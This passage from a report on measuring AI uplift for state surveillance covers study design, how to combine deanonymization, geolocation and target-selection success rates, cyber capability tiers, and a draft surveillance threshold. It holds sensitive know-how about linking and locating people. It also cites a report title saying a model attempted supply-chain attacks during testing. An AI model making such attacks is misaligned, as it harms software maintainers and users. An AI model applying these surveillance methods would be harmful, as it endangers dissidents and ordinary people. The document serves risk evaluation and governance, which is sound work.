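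Legal limits can keep the uplift small even in a rich state. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that its staff had received permission to search its purchased American phone location data only five times in two and a half years, according to ODNI's panel. A faster model would have added little to five authorised searches. If a future government removed the permission rule, the uplift could immediately become very large. Evaluators should therefore test what a model could do with the data a state holds, and not assume that today's rules will always restrict the state's use of that data.

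### A controlled study of uplift

None of these cases includes a comparison with similar officials who worked without AI. A controlled study could provide one by randomly assigning experienced investigators and novices to three groups. The first would use search engines, ordinary analysis software and data like that sold by brokers. The second would also have the best open-weight model. The third would have the new frontier model, with its refusals removed, in place of the open-weight model. All three groups would search the same invented or consenting population for the same kind of target.

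Half of each group should also receive records like those a state would hold. This would show whether the model helps more when people have more data, which is the main uncertainty in comparing rich and poor states. The evaluators would measure how many targets each person correctly found per hour, how many innocent people they flagged, and how well novices did compared with experts. The ratio of hours with and without the model would measure how much labour it saves, and the narrowing of the gap between novices and experts would measure how much skill it replaces.

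The baseline also affects how many participants the study needs. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in each group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their results and $\delta$ is the difference the study should be able to detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose investigators find 20 targets on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Detecting a model that doubles their output would take only about four people per group, though a careful study would use more. Detecting a 10% improvement over a rival's model would take about 400.

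A small study could therefore detect a large uplift over a pre-AI baseline but easily miss the difference between two successive models. A company shouldn't treat "no significant difference from the previous model" as proof that the new one adds nothing. A study would need fewer participants if each one worked both with and without the model, on different cases and in random order.

Realistic data would be the hardest to provide. Developers don't have a government's phone records, and they shouldn't borrow them. Invented records harm no one, but the artificial posts in Anthropic's account-linking test were repetitive and unnatural, which could make people easier or harder to find than in real life. Volunteers have real histories but, like the Hacker News users, probably aren't trying to hide.

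Time also limits the study, because a participant who gets a model for two days won't build the kind of system an intelligence service could develop over six months. The study should give participants a well-made set of tools, comparable to AutoProfiler, and the evaluators should report the results as a lower bound on the model's capability. Testing how much the model helps with building tools would require a separate study in which engineers with and without the model build a system for an artificial phone network.

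Even a well-run study would miss some of what determines uplift in practice. Volunteers in a laboratory don't fear punishment for protecting a suspect, and they can't arrest anyone. The evaluators would also have to withhold the most effective methods, which would make the results harder for others to check. They could still publish the baseline, the error rates and the hours each group needed, and let an independent team inspect the rest in private.

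## Combining separate attack results into an end-to-end estimate

A controlled study can show how much a model improves one kind of search. But to harm someone, a government has to collect data, identify people, choose targets, find them and act, and a model that is excellent at one of these tasks may be poor at another. Nobody appears to have published an end-to-end estimate for AI surveillance, so an evaluator would have to assemble one from studies that weren't designed to be combined.

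### The chain from data to action

| Function | What counts as success | Published measurements for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain data | The data include the person sought | None |
| Link identities | The right name or account goes with the data | Several, mostly on people who weren't hiding |
| Infer attributes | The facts inferred about the person are right | Several |
| Select targets | The people chosen are the ones the government wants | Little beyond one small simulated test |
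| Keep locating them | The government can find the person for as long as it wants | Single locations only |
| Act | Officials detain, threaten or otherwise harm the person | None |

The gaps at both ends are unsurprising, because obtaining data and acting on the results depend mostly on a government's powers. The misuse cases that Anthropic described show that states can feed phone records and social media posts to a model, but not what share of their targets the data covered. For action, the Xinjiang bulletin reports that officials locked up 67% of the people flagged in one week, but another government might detain almost nobody.

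Attribute inference and linking also overlap. Chen and colleagues give an example in which an agent infers a student's university from a post about food near campus, then uses that inference to find the student's name on a conference's public list of papers. Here the inference makes the linking possible. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes linked records to a person without being asked. An evaluator who treats the two functions as separate obstacles could count the same difficulty twice.

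### Locating a photograph

Photo geolocation, or working out where someone took a picture, is one of the better-measured parts of finding people. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on 4,536 pictures from Flickr. Each picture was one attempt, which succeeded if the guess was within 1 km of the true location. Working from the image alone, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 24% of the pictures and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 17%.

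GeoRanker, a specialised system that compares each picture with a database of about four million others, seemed to do better, at 33%. But the database contained some of the test pictures and many more by the same photographers. After Jiang and colleagues removed the test pictures and a random selection of others, GeoRanker's score fell to 25%. When they instead removed everything by the test photographers, leaving a database of the same size, it fell to 12%. So about half of the 25% depended on having other pictures by the same photographer.

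Each score could be right for a different kind of attacker. Police who have copied a suspect's phone have hundreds of that person's pictures, many tagged with a location, while a stalker with one picture taken by a stranger has nothing to compare it with. Using the wrong score in a chain would make the estimate wrong by a factor of two, before counting errors from any other step.

The 24% is also a share of pictures, whereas a deanonymization study usually counts people. If someone posted ten pictures and Gemini had an independent 24% chance of locating each, it would locate at least one correctly 94% of the time. But the attacker wouldn't know which one, and if all ten showed the same kitchen, Gemini would probably fail on all of them. Even a correct answer only shows where someone took a picture, perhaps years ago.

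### What three averages can tell you

Suppose a government has to link a person's account, infer that the person belongs to a banned group, and locate them. Writing $L$, $I$ and $G$ for success at each step, the chance of completing all three is

$$P(L, I, G) = P(L) \times P(I \mid L) \times P(G \mid L, I)$$

The second term is the inference success rate among people the government has already linked, and the third is the location success rate among people for whom both earlier steps succeeded. Published studies hardly ever report these conditional rates, and instead give an average for everyone in their own test.

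If the averages are 70%, 60% and 50%, multiplying them gives 21%. That is correct only if success at one step says nothing about success at the next. Without that assumption, all the averages establish is

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2) \;\le\; P(L, I, G) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2, p_3)$$

which here means anything from 0% to 50%. The result is 50% if everyone the government can locate is also someone it can link and classify. It can be zero because the failures, at 30%, 40% and 50%, add up to more than 100%, so they could cover the whole population between them. That might happen if linking worked only on people who write long posts and location worked only on people who share pictures, and few people did both.

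High success rates narrow the range considerably. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time, the full attack must succeed between 70% and 90% of the time. But these limits hold only if all three averages describe the same population, and the studies cover different ones: academics, Flickr users and Hacker News members. For a group that nobody has tested, these results don't justify even the 0% to 50% range.

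### Talkative people and careful people

In practice, success at one step probably makes success at the next more likely, because people who reveal a lot are easier to link, classify and locate. The table shows an invented population, half talkative and half careful, with the same three averages as before. Within each half, the steps are independent.

| Group | Link | Infer | Locate | All three |
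|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 95% | 90% | 85% | 73% |
| Careful | 45% | 30% | 15% | 2% |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 50% | 37% |

Multiplying the averages therefore gives 21%, when the correct figure for the population is 37%, so an evaluator who relied on it would underestimate the danger of mass surveillance. The same estimate is about ten times too high for careful people, such as experienced dissidents.

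Real differences between people can be at least this large, as the gap between professors and actors in Wen and Li's tests shows. Neither Wen and Li nor Lermen and colleagues followed the same people through every step from linking to location, so we don't know how strong the correlation is across a whole surveillance chain. Evaluators should at least report results separately for people who post a lot and people who post little.

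### Steps inside two deanonymization studies

Lermen and colleagues measured successive attack stages on the same people. In the experiment that split Reddit users' histories by date, the search stage ranked the right candidate first for about 60% of users and among the top 15 for just over 80%. A reasoning model then picked one of the 15 candidates, and a final stage sorted the proposed matches by plausibility.

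| Stages used | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Search and reasoning | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| Search, reasoning and sorting | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The shortlist limits final recall because the later stages can't choose somebody who isn't on it. About 80% of users were on the shortlist and final recall was 67.3%, so the later stages succeeded for about 84% of the users they could have found. Multiplying 80% by 84% gives the final recall because the 84% covers only users on the shortlist.

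The more natural figure for search is the 60% of users whose match came first, but an evaluator who used it would have concluded that the whole method could never exceed 60%. The right measure of a step depends on what it passes to the next one. Sorting has no success rate to multiply, because it finds no new candidates. It raises recall by putting correct matches ahead of wrong ones, so the attacker can accept more correct matches before the errors reach 10%.

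Wen and Li's results nearly match the simple rule of multiplying the success rates of the steps. In their best setup for retrieval, the person's name appeared in the search results for 53.3% of the invented interviews. Across all the setups with web search, models gave the right name 91.2% of the time once it had appeared. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated accuracy of 48.6% for the best retrieval setup, close to its measured accuracy of 48.1%.

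The agreement is partly luck, because searching wasn't the only way to identify people. Three models with downloadable weights named 15% to 28% of the people from memory, without web access. For two of them, Wen and Li estimate that blocking the searchable evidence would still leave about half of the successes. Multiplying success rates along one route gives too low an estimate when an attacker has a second route.

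### A test in a simulated city

*Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) came closer to testing a whole chain. It simulated the daily lives of about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and generated phone, bank, licence-plate and official records from them. Sixteen models then queried the records to complete 32 tasks, with one attempt and 20 minutes for each. Scores ran from 1 for a fully correct answer to −1 for a wrong one, with 0 for declining to answer, so they aren't success rates.

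Every model earned at least half marks for naming the resident who carried a particular phone, and 11 of the 16 correctly identified where a person was at a given minute. But no model earned any credit for listing the organisations a resident belonged to, or for working out who had met at a particular venue. A security service would need to do both to map an opposition movement.

Selecting people was harder still. In five tasks, the model had to say who had just committed a violent crime, and no model named a perpetrator. In a sixth, it had to identify who was taking part in a protest. Nine models gave no answer, including GPT-6 Astra, which refused because political participation is sensitive. The best of the other seven scored 0.36. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 0.75 on the tasks about linking records and reconstructing routines but −0.38 on the tasks about live incidents, so the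 first score alone would have been a very poor guide to the second.

This is useful evidence that good component scores don't guarantee a good investigation, but only weak evidence that models can't select targets. A model able to solve 45% of such crimes would fail all five about one time in 20. The models also had only the records available 8 to 25 minutes after each crime, and Semenov and Dorofeev deliberately kept some cases that the records might not settle. A government looking for its critics has months to search, and the critics may have written hundreds of posts.

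### Errors, retries and evasion

An early mistake can make every later step worthless. In one of the simulated shootings, Fable 5.1 kept only phones that had contacted the network while the shots were being fired. The gunman's phone had disconnected a minute earlier, so the first filter removed the gunman. The model then ranked the remaining people and never rechecked the filter.

A wrong link can also pass every later step and lead the government to an innocent person. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model links 700 of 1,000 targets correctly, links 100 to the wrong person and gives no answer for the rest. If 60% of both the correct and the wrong links pass the next step, and 50% of those pass the last, the government reaches 210 targets and 30 people it wasn't looking for. Multiplying success rates gives only the first number, so an end-to-end estimate needs a separate count of the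 people wrongly reached.

Retries and human help can raise the end-to-end success rate. A step with a 50% chance of success would succeed 87.5% of the time in three independent tries, if someone could recognise the right answer. But retrying doesn't help when a model fails because the person has left no useful traces. Repetition can be more valuable for removing mistakes, which is why Wen and Li kept only the names that came up consistently in repeated searches. An experienced officer could also have noticed that the filter in the shooting case was too strict. A model's unaided score may therefore be well below what a model and an officer could achieve together.

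Targets can also try to evade surveillance. Wen and Li replaced identifying details in 143 interviews with plausible false ones, and average accuracy fell from 75% to 34%. No model identified the right person in 44 of the interviews, but in other cases some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. In one of Semenov and Dorofeev's tasks, a man left his phone at home while he drove across the city. Five of the nine models that ran the final version were not misled, because cameras had recorded his number plate. Evasion that defeats one source of data may fail against a government that holds several, so evaluators can't subtract a fixed amount from their estimate to account for careful targets.

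### Ways to estimate the whole chain

The most informative method is conditional testing, which runs every step of the attack on the same people and gives each step the previous step's output, including any mistakes. The subjects can be volunteers or invented people. If the test starts with 200 volunteers and the conditional success rates are 70%, 60% and 50%, the attack has succeeded on 140 volunteers after the first step, 84 after the second and 42 after the third. The end-to-end rate is 21%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Evaluators should also run each step on corrected input to measure how much of the failure came from earlier mistakes. The result applies only to people like the volunteers and to the data the evaluators supplied.

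In a full-chain exercise, a team is given the model and a goal, such as finding the organisers of an invented movement, and decides how to reach it. Some of the volunteers could be paid to hide. A success would show that people with those resources can complete the chain, at least up to the point of action. A failure would prove less, since another team might have done better. These exercises are expensive with real people, but Semenov and Dorofeev built their city in about three and a half months, as a team of two with a great deal of help from AI.

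In expert elicitation, evaluators ask people with relevant experience, such as former investigators, to estimate rates that nobody has measured. The questions should be conditional, for example, "Of the organisers whom the police have already identified, how many could they still locate after six months?" Evaluators can include questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. The estimates can provide a rough range and help evaluators decide what to test next, but they can't establish that a model has crossed a threshold, particularly if the experts have all read the same few papers.

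A simulation can combine the results of the other methods, using an uncertainty range for each step, as some cyber risk models already do. It picks a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is, but the simulation adds no new evidence. If it picks each value independently, without distinguishing talkative people from careful ones, it also repeats the mistake of multiplying averages.

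All four methods need a second run without the model, because a threshold depends on uplift. Small improvements at each step can compound into a large one across the chain. If a model raised each of five conditional rates from 50% to 60%, the end-to-end rate would rise from 3.1% to 7.8%, about two and a half times as high.

### How one unmeasured step can dominate

The table gives invented ranges for a government that is looking for 1,000 people. Each rate is conditional on the earlier steps.

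| Step | Lowest plausible rate | Highest plausible rate | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain data | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Link identities | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Infer attributes | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Select targets | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Keep locating them | 30% | 60% | 2 |

If every rate is at its lowest, the government would probably reach nobody, and if every rate is at its highest, it would reach 146 people. The highest result is about 250 times the lowest, and most of that gap comes from target selection. If researchers measured the other four steps perfectly, the highest result would still be 50 times the lowest. If they instead showed only that target selection succeeds at least 10% of the time, the highest result would be 25 times the lowest.

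For a product of rates $r_i$, the uncertainties add up on a logarithmic scale:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log P) = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}(\log r_i)$$

as long as learning one rate wouldn't change the estimate of another. If every value within a range is equally likely on that scale, target selection accounts for about 95% of the total variance. Another paper on deanonymization would hardly change the estimate, however good it was.

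The estimate depends even on how an analyst represents uncertainty about a rate. If all target selection rates between 1% and 50% are treated as equally likely, the average is about 25%. If they are treated as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, which gives small rates more weight, the average is about 13%. This halves the expected number of people reached, with the same range and evidence. An analyst should publish both versions, and a developer shouldn't base a decision about safeguards on an average that depends so heavily on this choice.

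Evaluators should therefore start by properly testing target selection, using both talkative and careful subjects. The table leaves out the action step because its rate depends far more on the government than on the model. Evaluators can state that rate as an assumption in a threat scenario.

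## What cyber capability tiers teach about using attack benchmarks

Cybersecurity researchers also had many tests of single skills and no agreed way to turn the scores into an estimate of harm. AI companies still set capability thresholds for cyberattacks, and OpenAI has applied its highest one to a model. Some of what the companies learned applies to surveillance, but cyberattacks are in several ways easier to measure.

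### From hacking exercises to risk tiers

The most common test of a model's hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench, a widely used benchmark, has 40 of these exercises. Another benchmark, BountyBench, uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

The companies don't mention any benchmark in their thresholds. They use "exploit" to mean a working method of taking advantage of a flaw. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protection against attack.

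| Threshold | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by carrying out whole attacks on fairly well-protected targets without human help, or by finding and exploiting, also unaided, flaws that would be useful in real attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Either "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", unaided, for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from only a general goal |
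| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Give "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

OpenAI's tiers describe what a model can do, while Google's level depends on the harm that results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High tier without reaching Google's level. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It put off defining one, then dropped the category in February 2026.

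*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises companies because they often don't make clear whether a threshold applies to the model alone or to the model used by a particular kind of person. OpenAI leaves this unclear in its High tier for cyberattacks, which doesn't specify who is using the model, whereas its High tier for biological weapons specifies novices.

No fixed score proves that a model has reached any of these levels. Google starts with "early warning evaluations", in which it tries to give the model the tools and computing power an attacker would probably use. A result above the alert threshold leads to a closer assessment. If that assessment shows the model is still far from the critical level, Google may change the alert threshold.

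### Looking for expensive steps

One way to connect test scores with real attacks is to identify which steps take attackers the most time or expertise. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the time or expertise these steps require. For example, finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months, which limits how many groups can use one.

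The team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, by actors from more than 20 countries. They chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware, and divided each into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's goal. To find the bottlenecks, they used records of real break-ins and asked experts to compare the costs of different stages in past attacks. They then selected 50 unpublished exercises that tested the skills needed at those bottlenecks.

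Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowed up to 30 commands per exercise, solved 11 of the 50: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that current AI could mainly help attackers work faster and attack more targets, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

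Gemini's results by skill were more informative than its total score. Existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws, Gemini's weakest skill, and often neglected avoiding detection, its strongest. The percentage for each skill is rough, though, because it is based on only a small share of the 50 exercises.

The team also proposed measuring how much time and expertise a model saves, and combining these measurements into a "cost differential score". But their main results are success rates at each bottleneck, which don't show how much time or expertise an attacker would save. These rates can also go out of date quickly. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical tier because of its skill at exploiting flaws.

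### From benchmark tasks to yearly damage

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, tried to estimate the damage itself. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different attacks, from simple phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each model has the form

$$\text{expected yearly damage} = A \times F \times P \times D$$

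where $A$ is the number of attackers, $F$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ is the damage from each success. $P$ is itself a product of conditional success rates for the steps of the attack.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the four numbers to 120 groups, 30 attempts, 8% and $250,000, the expected damage rises to $72 million a year. That is 3.6 times as much, although none of the four numbers doubled.

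Murray's team first estimated the four factors assuming AI gave attackers no significant help. They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular Cybench or BountyBench task. The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses, and a simulation combined these into a range for the total damage.

The method's weak point is inferring a change in real attacks from a benchmark task. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect the two, so the method relies on expert judgment. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small businesses. That attack alone required about 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it.

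For the other eight attacks, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts. They could compare its answers with the human answers for ransomware against small businesses. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of how much AI would increase total damage sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

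The AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers think the reductions occurred partly because Claude estimated that AI tools would hinder these attackers, and partly because its ranges were narrower than the baseline's. A narrower range that leaves out rare but very costly attacks can lower the average even if AI doesn't make anyone safer.

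Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The models leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get around a developer's safeguards. The exercise is more useful for showing where experts disagree. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance that an attack would succeed. Better hacking benchmarks alone would probably not settle those disagreements.

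### When a benchmark stops being useful

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve almost all of its tasks, so their scores no longer show which model is stronger. Murray's team chose Cybench partly because it wasn't saturated. GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of it in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% by late 2025. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues excluded Cybench from their work because it was saturated. Once a model solves every task, SaferAI's method gives the same estimate for it as for any better model.

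Two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable either. CyberGym tests models on real software flaws. GPT-5.5 solved 81.8% of the subset OpenAI used, while the best published result on all 1,507 tasks was about 20%. Differences between the models may explain some of this gap, but the choice of tasks could easily explain much of it.

Anterola's team preferred a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The results show that an average over steps can be misleading.

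| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed the same number of steps on average, but Mythos Preview finished three times as many attacks. Some of that difference could be luck, since each model had only ten attempts. GPT-4o had a tenth of the other models' computing budget. In earlier tests on the network, increasing the budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, so a threshold based on such a test has to specify the budget.

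Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the whole attack. So that one lucky attempt doesn't trigger these safeguards, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success in any number of attempts meets this requirement. Requiring the lower end to exceed a stated rate, such as 5%, would provide the protection they wanted.

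They also estimated the damage in dollars, using a limit of $1 billion a year in added harm, a figure taken from California's SB 53. Their central estimate is that keeping a model like Mythos Preview below that limit would mean cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. This implies that a public release would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

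Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, not a year of attacks. Anterola and colleagues accept these limits and say their proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They base it on the fact that models released before 2026 never completed the attack and some newer ones do, which anyone can check.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

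OpenAI acted on Astra before it was sure of the model's tier. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI tightened the isolation of test environments, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, monitored Astra for risky actions, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

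The company confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the benchmark gives the model the flaws, their fixes and debugging tools, and combines the results of five attempts at each flaw. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that Astra can find flaws in any browser and break into it. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra scored 42.4% on a different test, ExploitGym.

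OpenAI also suspected that Astra's training data might have included some of the ExploitBench flaws, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on these than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits.

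These expert-led tests are much stronger evidence than the perfect score because they directly demonstrate part of what the Critical tier describes. But the tier requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's announcement gave only these two examples from the tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the testers may have used different targets and standards for "hardened". But they show that a tier can depend on words that competent evaluators might interpret differently.

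OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August and released the model on 3 September. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applied stricter refusals to users it considered high-risk and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that automated monitors check for unauthorised actions whenever the released model uses tools.

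Tiers can also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate sections for High and Critical evaluations in biology, but only a section for Critical evaluations in cybersecurity. If every new frontier model reaches High, that tier no longer distinguishes them.

### Methods that could work for surveillance

Tiers that describe outcomes should work for surveillance too. Cybench became saturated within about two years, but OpenAI could still apply its April 2025 definition of Critical to Astra. A surveillance tier should describe the work a model can do for an agency, not a score on a deanonymization test. Removing "bottlenecks to scaling" is an especially suitable criterion for surveillance, because a shortage of analysts often limits what an agency can do with its data. The definition would also have to specify the user and the data, and define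 any vague terms, to avoid a dispute like the one over "hardened".

Bottleneck analysis should also transfer to surveillance, but the data are poorer. Rodriguez and colleagues had thousands of recorded attempts, while AI companies have published far fewer surveillance cases and chose which ones to describe. The bottlenecks also vary between governments. Mali's intelligence service seems to have needed engineers, the US National Security Agency needed analysts, and the Stasi needed informants. Evaluators could interview former officials about several typical programmes, find out which tasks took the most skilled work, and test models on those. They would probably end up focusing less on account matching and more on choosing targets.

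Privacy benchmarks could serve as early-warning tests. A deanonymization score above a level fixed in advance would prompt a larger study but wouldn't decide the model's tier. The test should use accounts opened after the model was trained, as OpenAI used recently published flaws. But a low score wouldn't show that a model is safe, because a government with phone records that already include names may not need to deanonymize anyone.

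That limits how far a developer could copy OpenAI's precautionary step. A rule that applies safeguards whenever a company can't rule out a tier works only if the company can rule out that tier for some models. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one hard exercise in 12, so Google DeepMind had good reason to conclude that the model wasn't close to a breakthrough. No surveillance test yet provides similar evidence across the whole chain. If applied strictly today, the rule would cover nearly every capable model, and companies would probably ignore it.

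Semenov and Dorofeev's simulated city is a promising start because it includes tasks that no model completed. A larger set of such tasks could show that a model is still well short of a dangerous level.

### Where surveillance is harder to measure

Testers and attackers can usually see whether an exploit worked, so it is reasonable for ExploitBench to combine five attempts. But if a model gives the police five different names for the owner of an account, they can't tell which, if any, is right without further investigation. A surveillance benchmark therefore has to count wrong answers, which many hacking benchmarks can safely ignore.

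Cybersecurity researchers also have data on financial losses, though the data are poor. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, while Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide damage, within a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. These figures at least give researchers a dollar amount to debate. Governments rarely publish how many people they detained because of surveillance, and dollars would be the wrong unit for most of the harm.

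Adapting SaferAI's formula to state surveillance would take more than a new unit of damage. The formula suits thousands of criminals making separate attempts, but a security agency may run one programme continuously for years. The number of people under observation would have to replace the number of attempts, and the attackers might be a handful of governments whose decisions are hard to predict. Murray and colleagues also say their method works poorly when nobody could carry out an attack before AI, because the baseline is then zero. A poor state acquiring mass surveillance for the first time would present the same problem. Of their nine attacks, espionage is the closest to state surveillance, and it gave one of their least convincing results.

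Software makers can fix a flaw once someone reports it, but people can't take back what they have already revealed. OpenAI was reporting the two flaws that Astra found during the ExploitBench test. A person can delete an old post but not every copy of it, and can't change where they have been or easily change their face. Platforms can make bulk collection harder, which protects future posts more than old ones.

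This difference affects how strongly a developer should protect its model from theft. Google doesn't recommend the highest security for a model at its cyber level, partly because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage if someone stole the model's weights. That argument is much weaker for surveillance. Google could still argue, as it does for manipulation, that slower harm leaves more time to respond, but people in an authoritarian state may have few ways to respond.

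Companies and governments also share an interest in cyber defence. Most governments want their hospitals, banks and power stations to be secure, even if their intelligence agencies keep some security flaws secret for their own use. OpenAI can therefore ask government agencies to test a dangerous model and give trusted defenders early access.

For surveillance, a government that offers to test a model may also be the most dangerous potential user. Journalists and activists could use early access to check how easily someone could identify them, but the same tool would identify other people. Besides confirming that an applicant is a genuine security agency, the developer would need to know whom the agency intends to watch and whether an independent court can stop it, which are much harder to verify.

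## A surveillance threshold written out and tested

Nobody appears to have published a numerical capability threshold for surveillance. Frontier frameworks give unlawful surveillance less emphasis than other risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and they rarely set explicit numerical limits on any risk. A workshop paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), describes the thresholds and red lines so far proposed for AI as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. A few proposals without numbers are still useful.

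### Published proposals

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, urges governments to agree on prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026. The blog post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* supports the campaign and uses surveillance to illustrate two kinds of prohibition. A ban on use would forbid people from using AI for mass surveillance in public spaces. A ban on behaviour would require developers to build systems that can't conduct public surveillance, even for a user with a legitimate reason.

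The post doesn't define "mass", so nobody could test a model against either ban as it stands. It does suggest describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe an outcome in which AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They list mass surveillance combined with targeted repression as one of several routes to this outcome. The definition works well as the end of a threat scenario, but it would make a poor trigger for safeguards, because a government could track every opposition organiser in the country for years before anyone could show that its power had become irreversible.

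The cyber section of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a limit on models that make cyber operations more effective against "previously unaffected targets". The same idea would be useful in a surveillance threshold, which would cover models that let a government watch people it previously had to ignore.

### An illustrative threshold

The threshold below is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and no company or government has proposed it.

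> A model crosses the threshold if a security agency could use it, or a system built with it, to find at least half of a hidden group of 10,000 dissidents and track them for a year. The agency has three analysts and holds the messages, call records and public posts of 10 million people. At least 90% of the people it identifies as dissidents must belong to the group. The work must cost less than $100 per dissident tracked, and no more than a tenth of what the same result would cost with 2021 tools.

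Tracking someone means the agency could work out where they were within a day, whenever it wanted to. It must still be able to do this for half the original group at the end of the year. The cost includes data, computing, software and analysts' time, but not arrests.

At $100 for each of 5,000 people tracked, the agency has a budget of $500,000. Three analysts who work 2,000 hours a year at $50 an hour cost $300,000, which leaves $200,000 for everything else. With 5,556 names on the list, the analysts can spend about 65 minutes a year on each. A model that meets the threshold must therefore do nearly all the work itself.

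At the prices assumed earlier, computing would cost too much to meet the threshold. The two-stage search of the population came to $300,000, and one $2 run a week for each person on the list would add $578,000. Prices would have to fall to less than a quarter of their assumed level. If they halved every year, a model that was already accurate enough could cross the threshold a little over two years after its release.

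### What each condition does

| Condition | Reason for it | What would happen without it |
|---|---|---|
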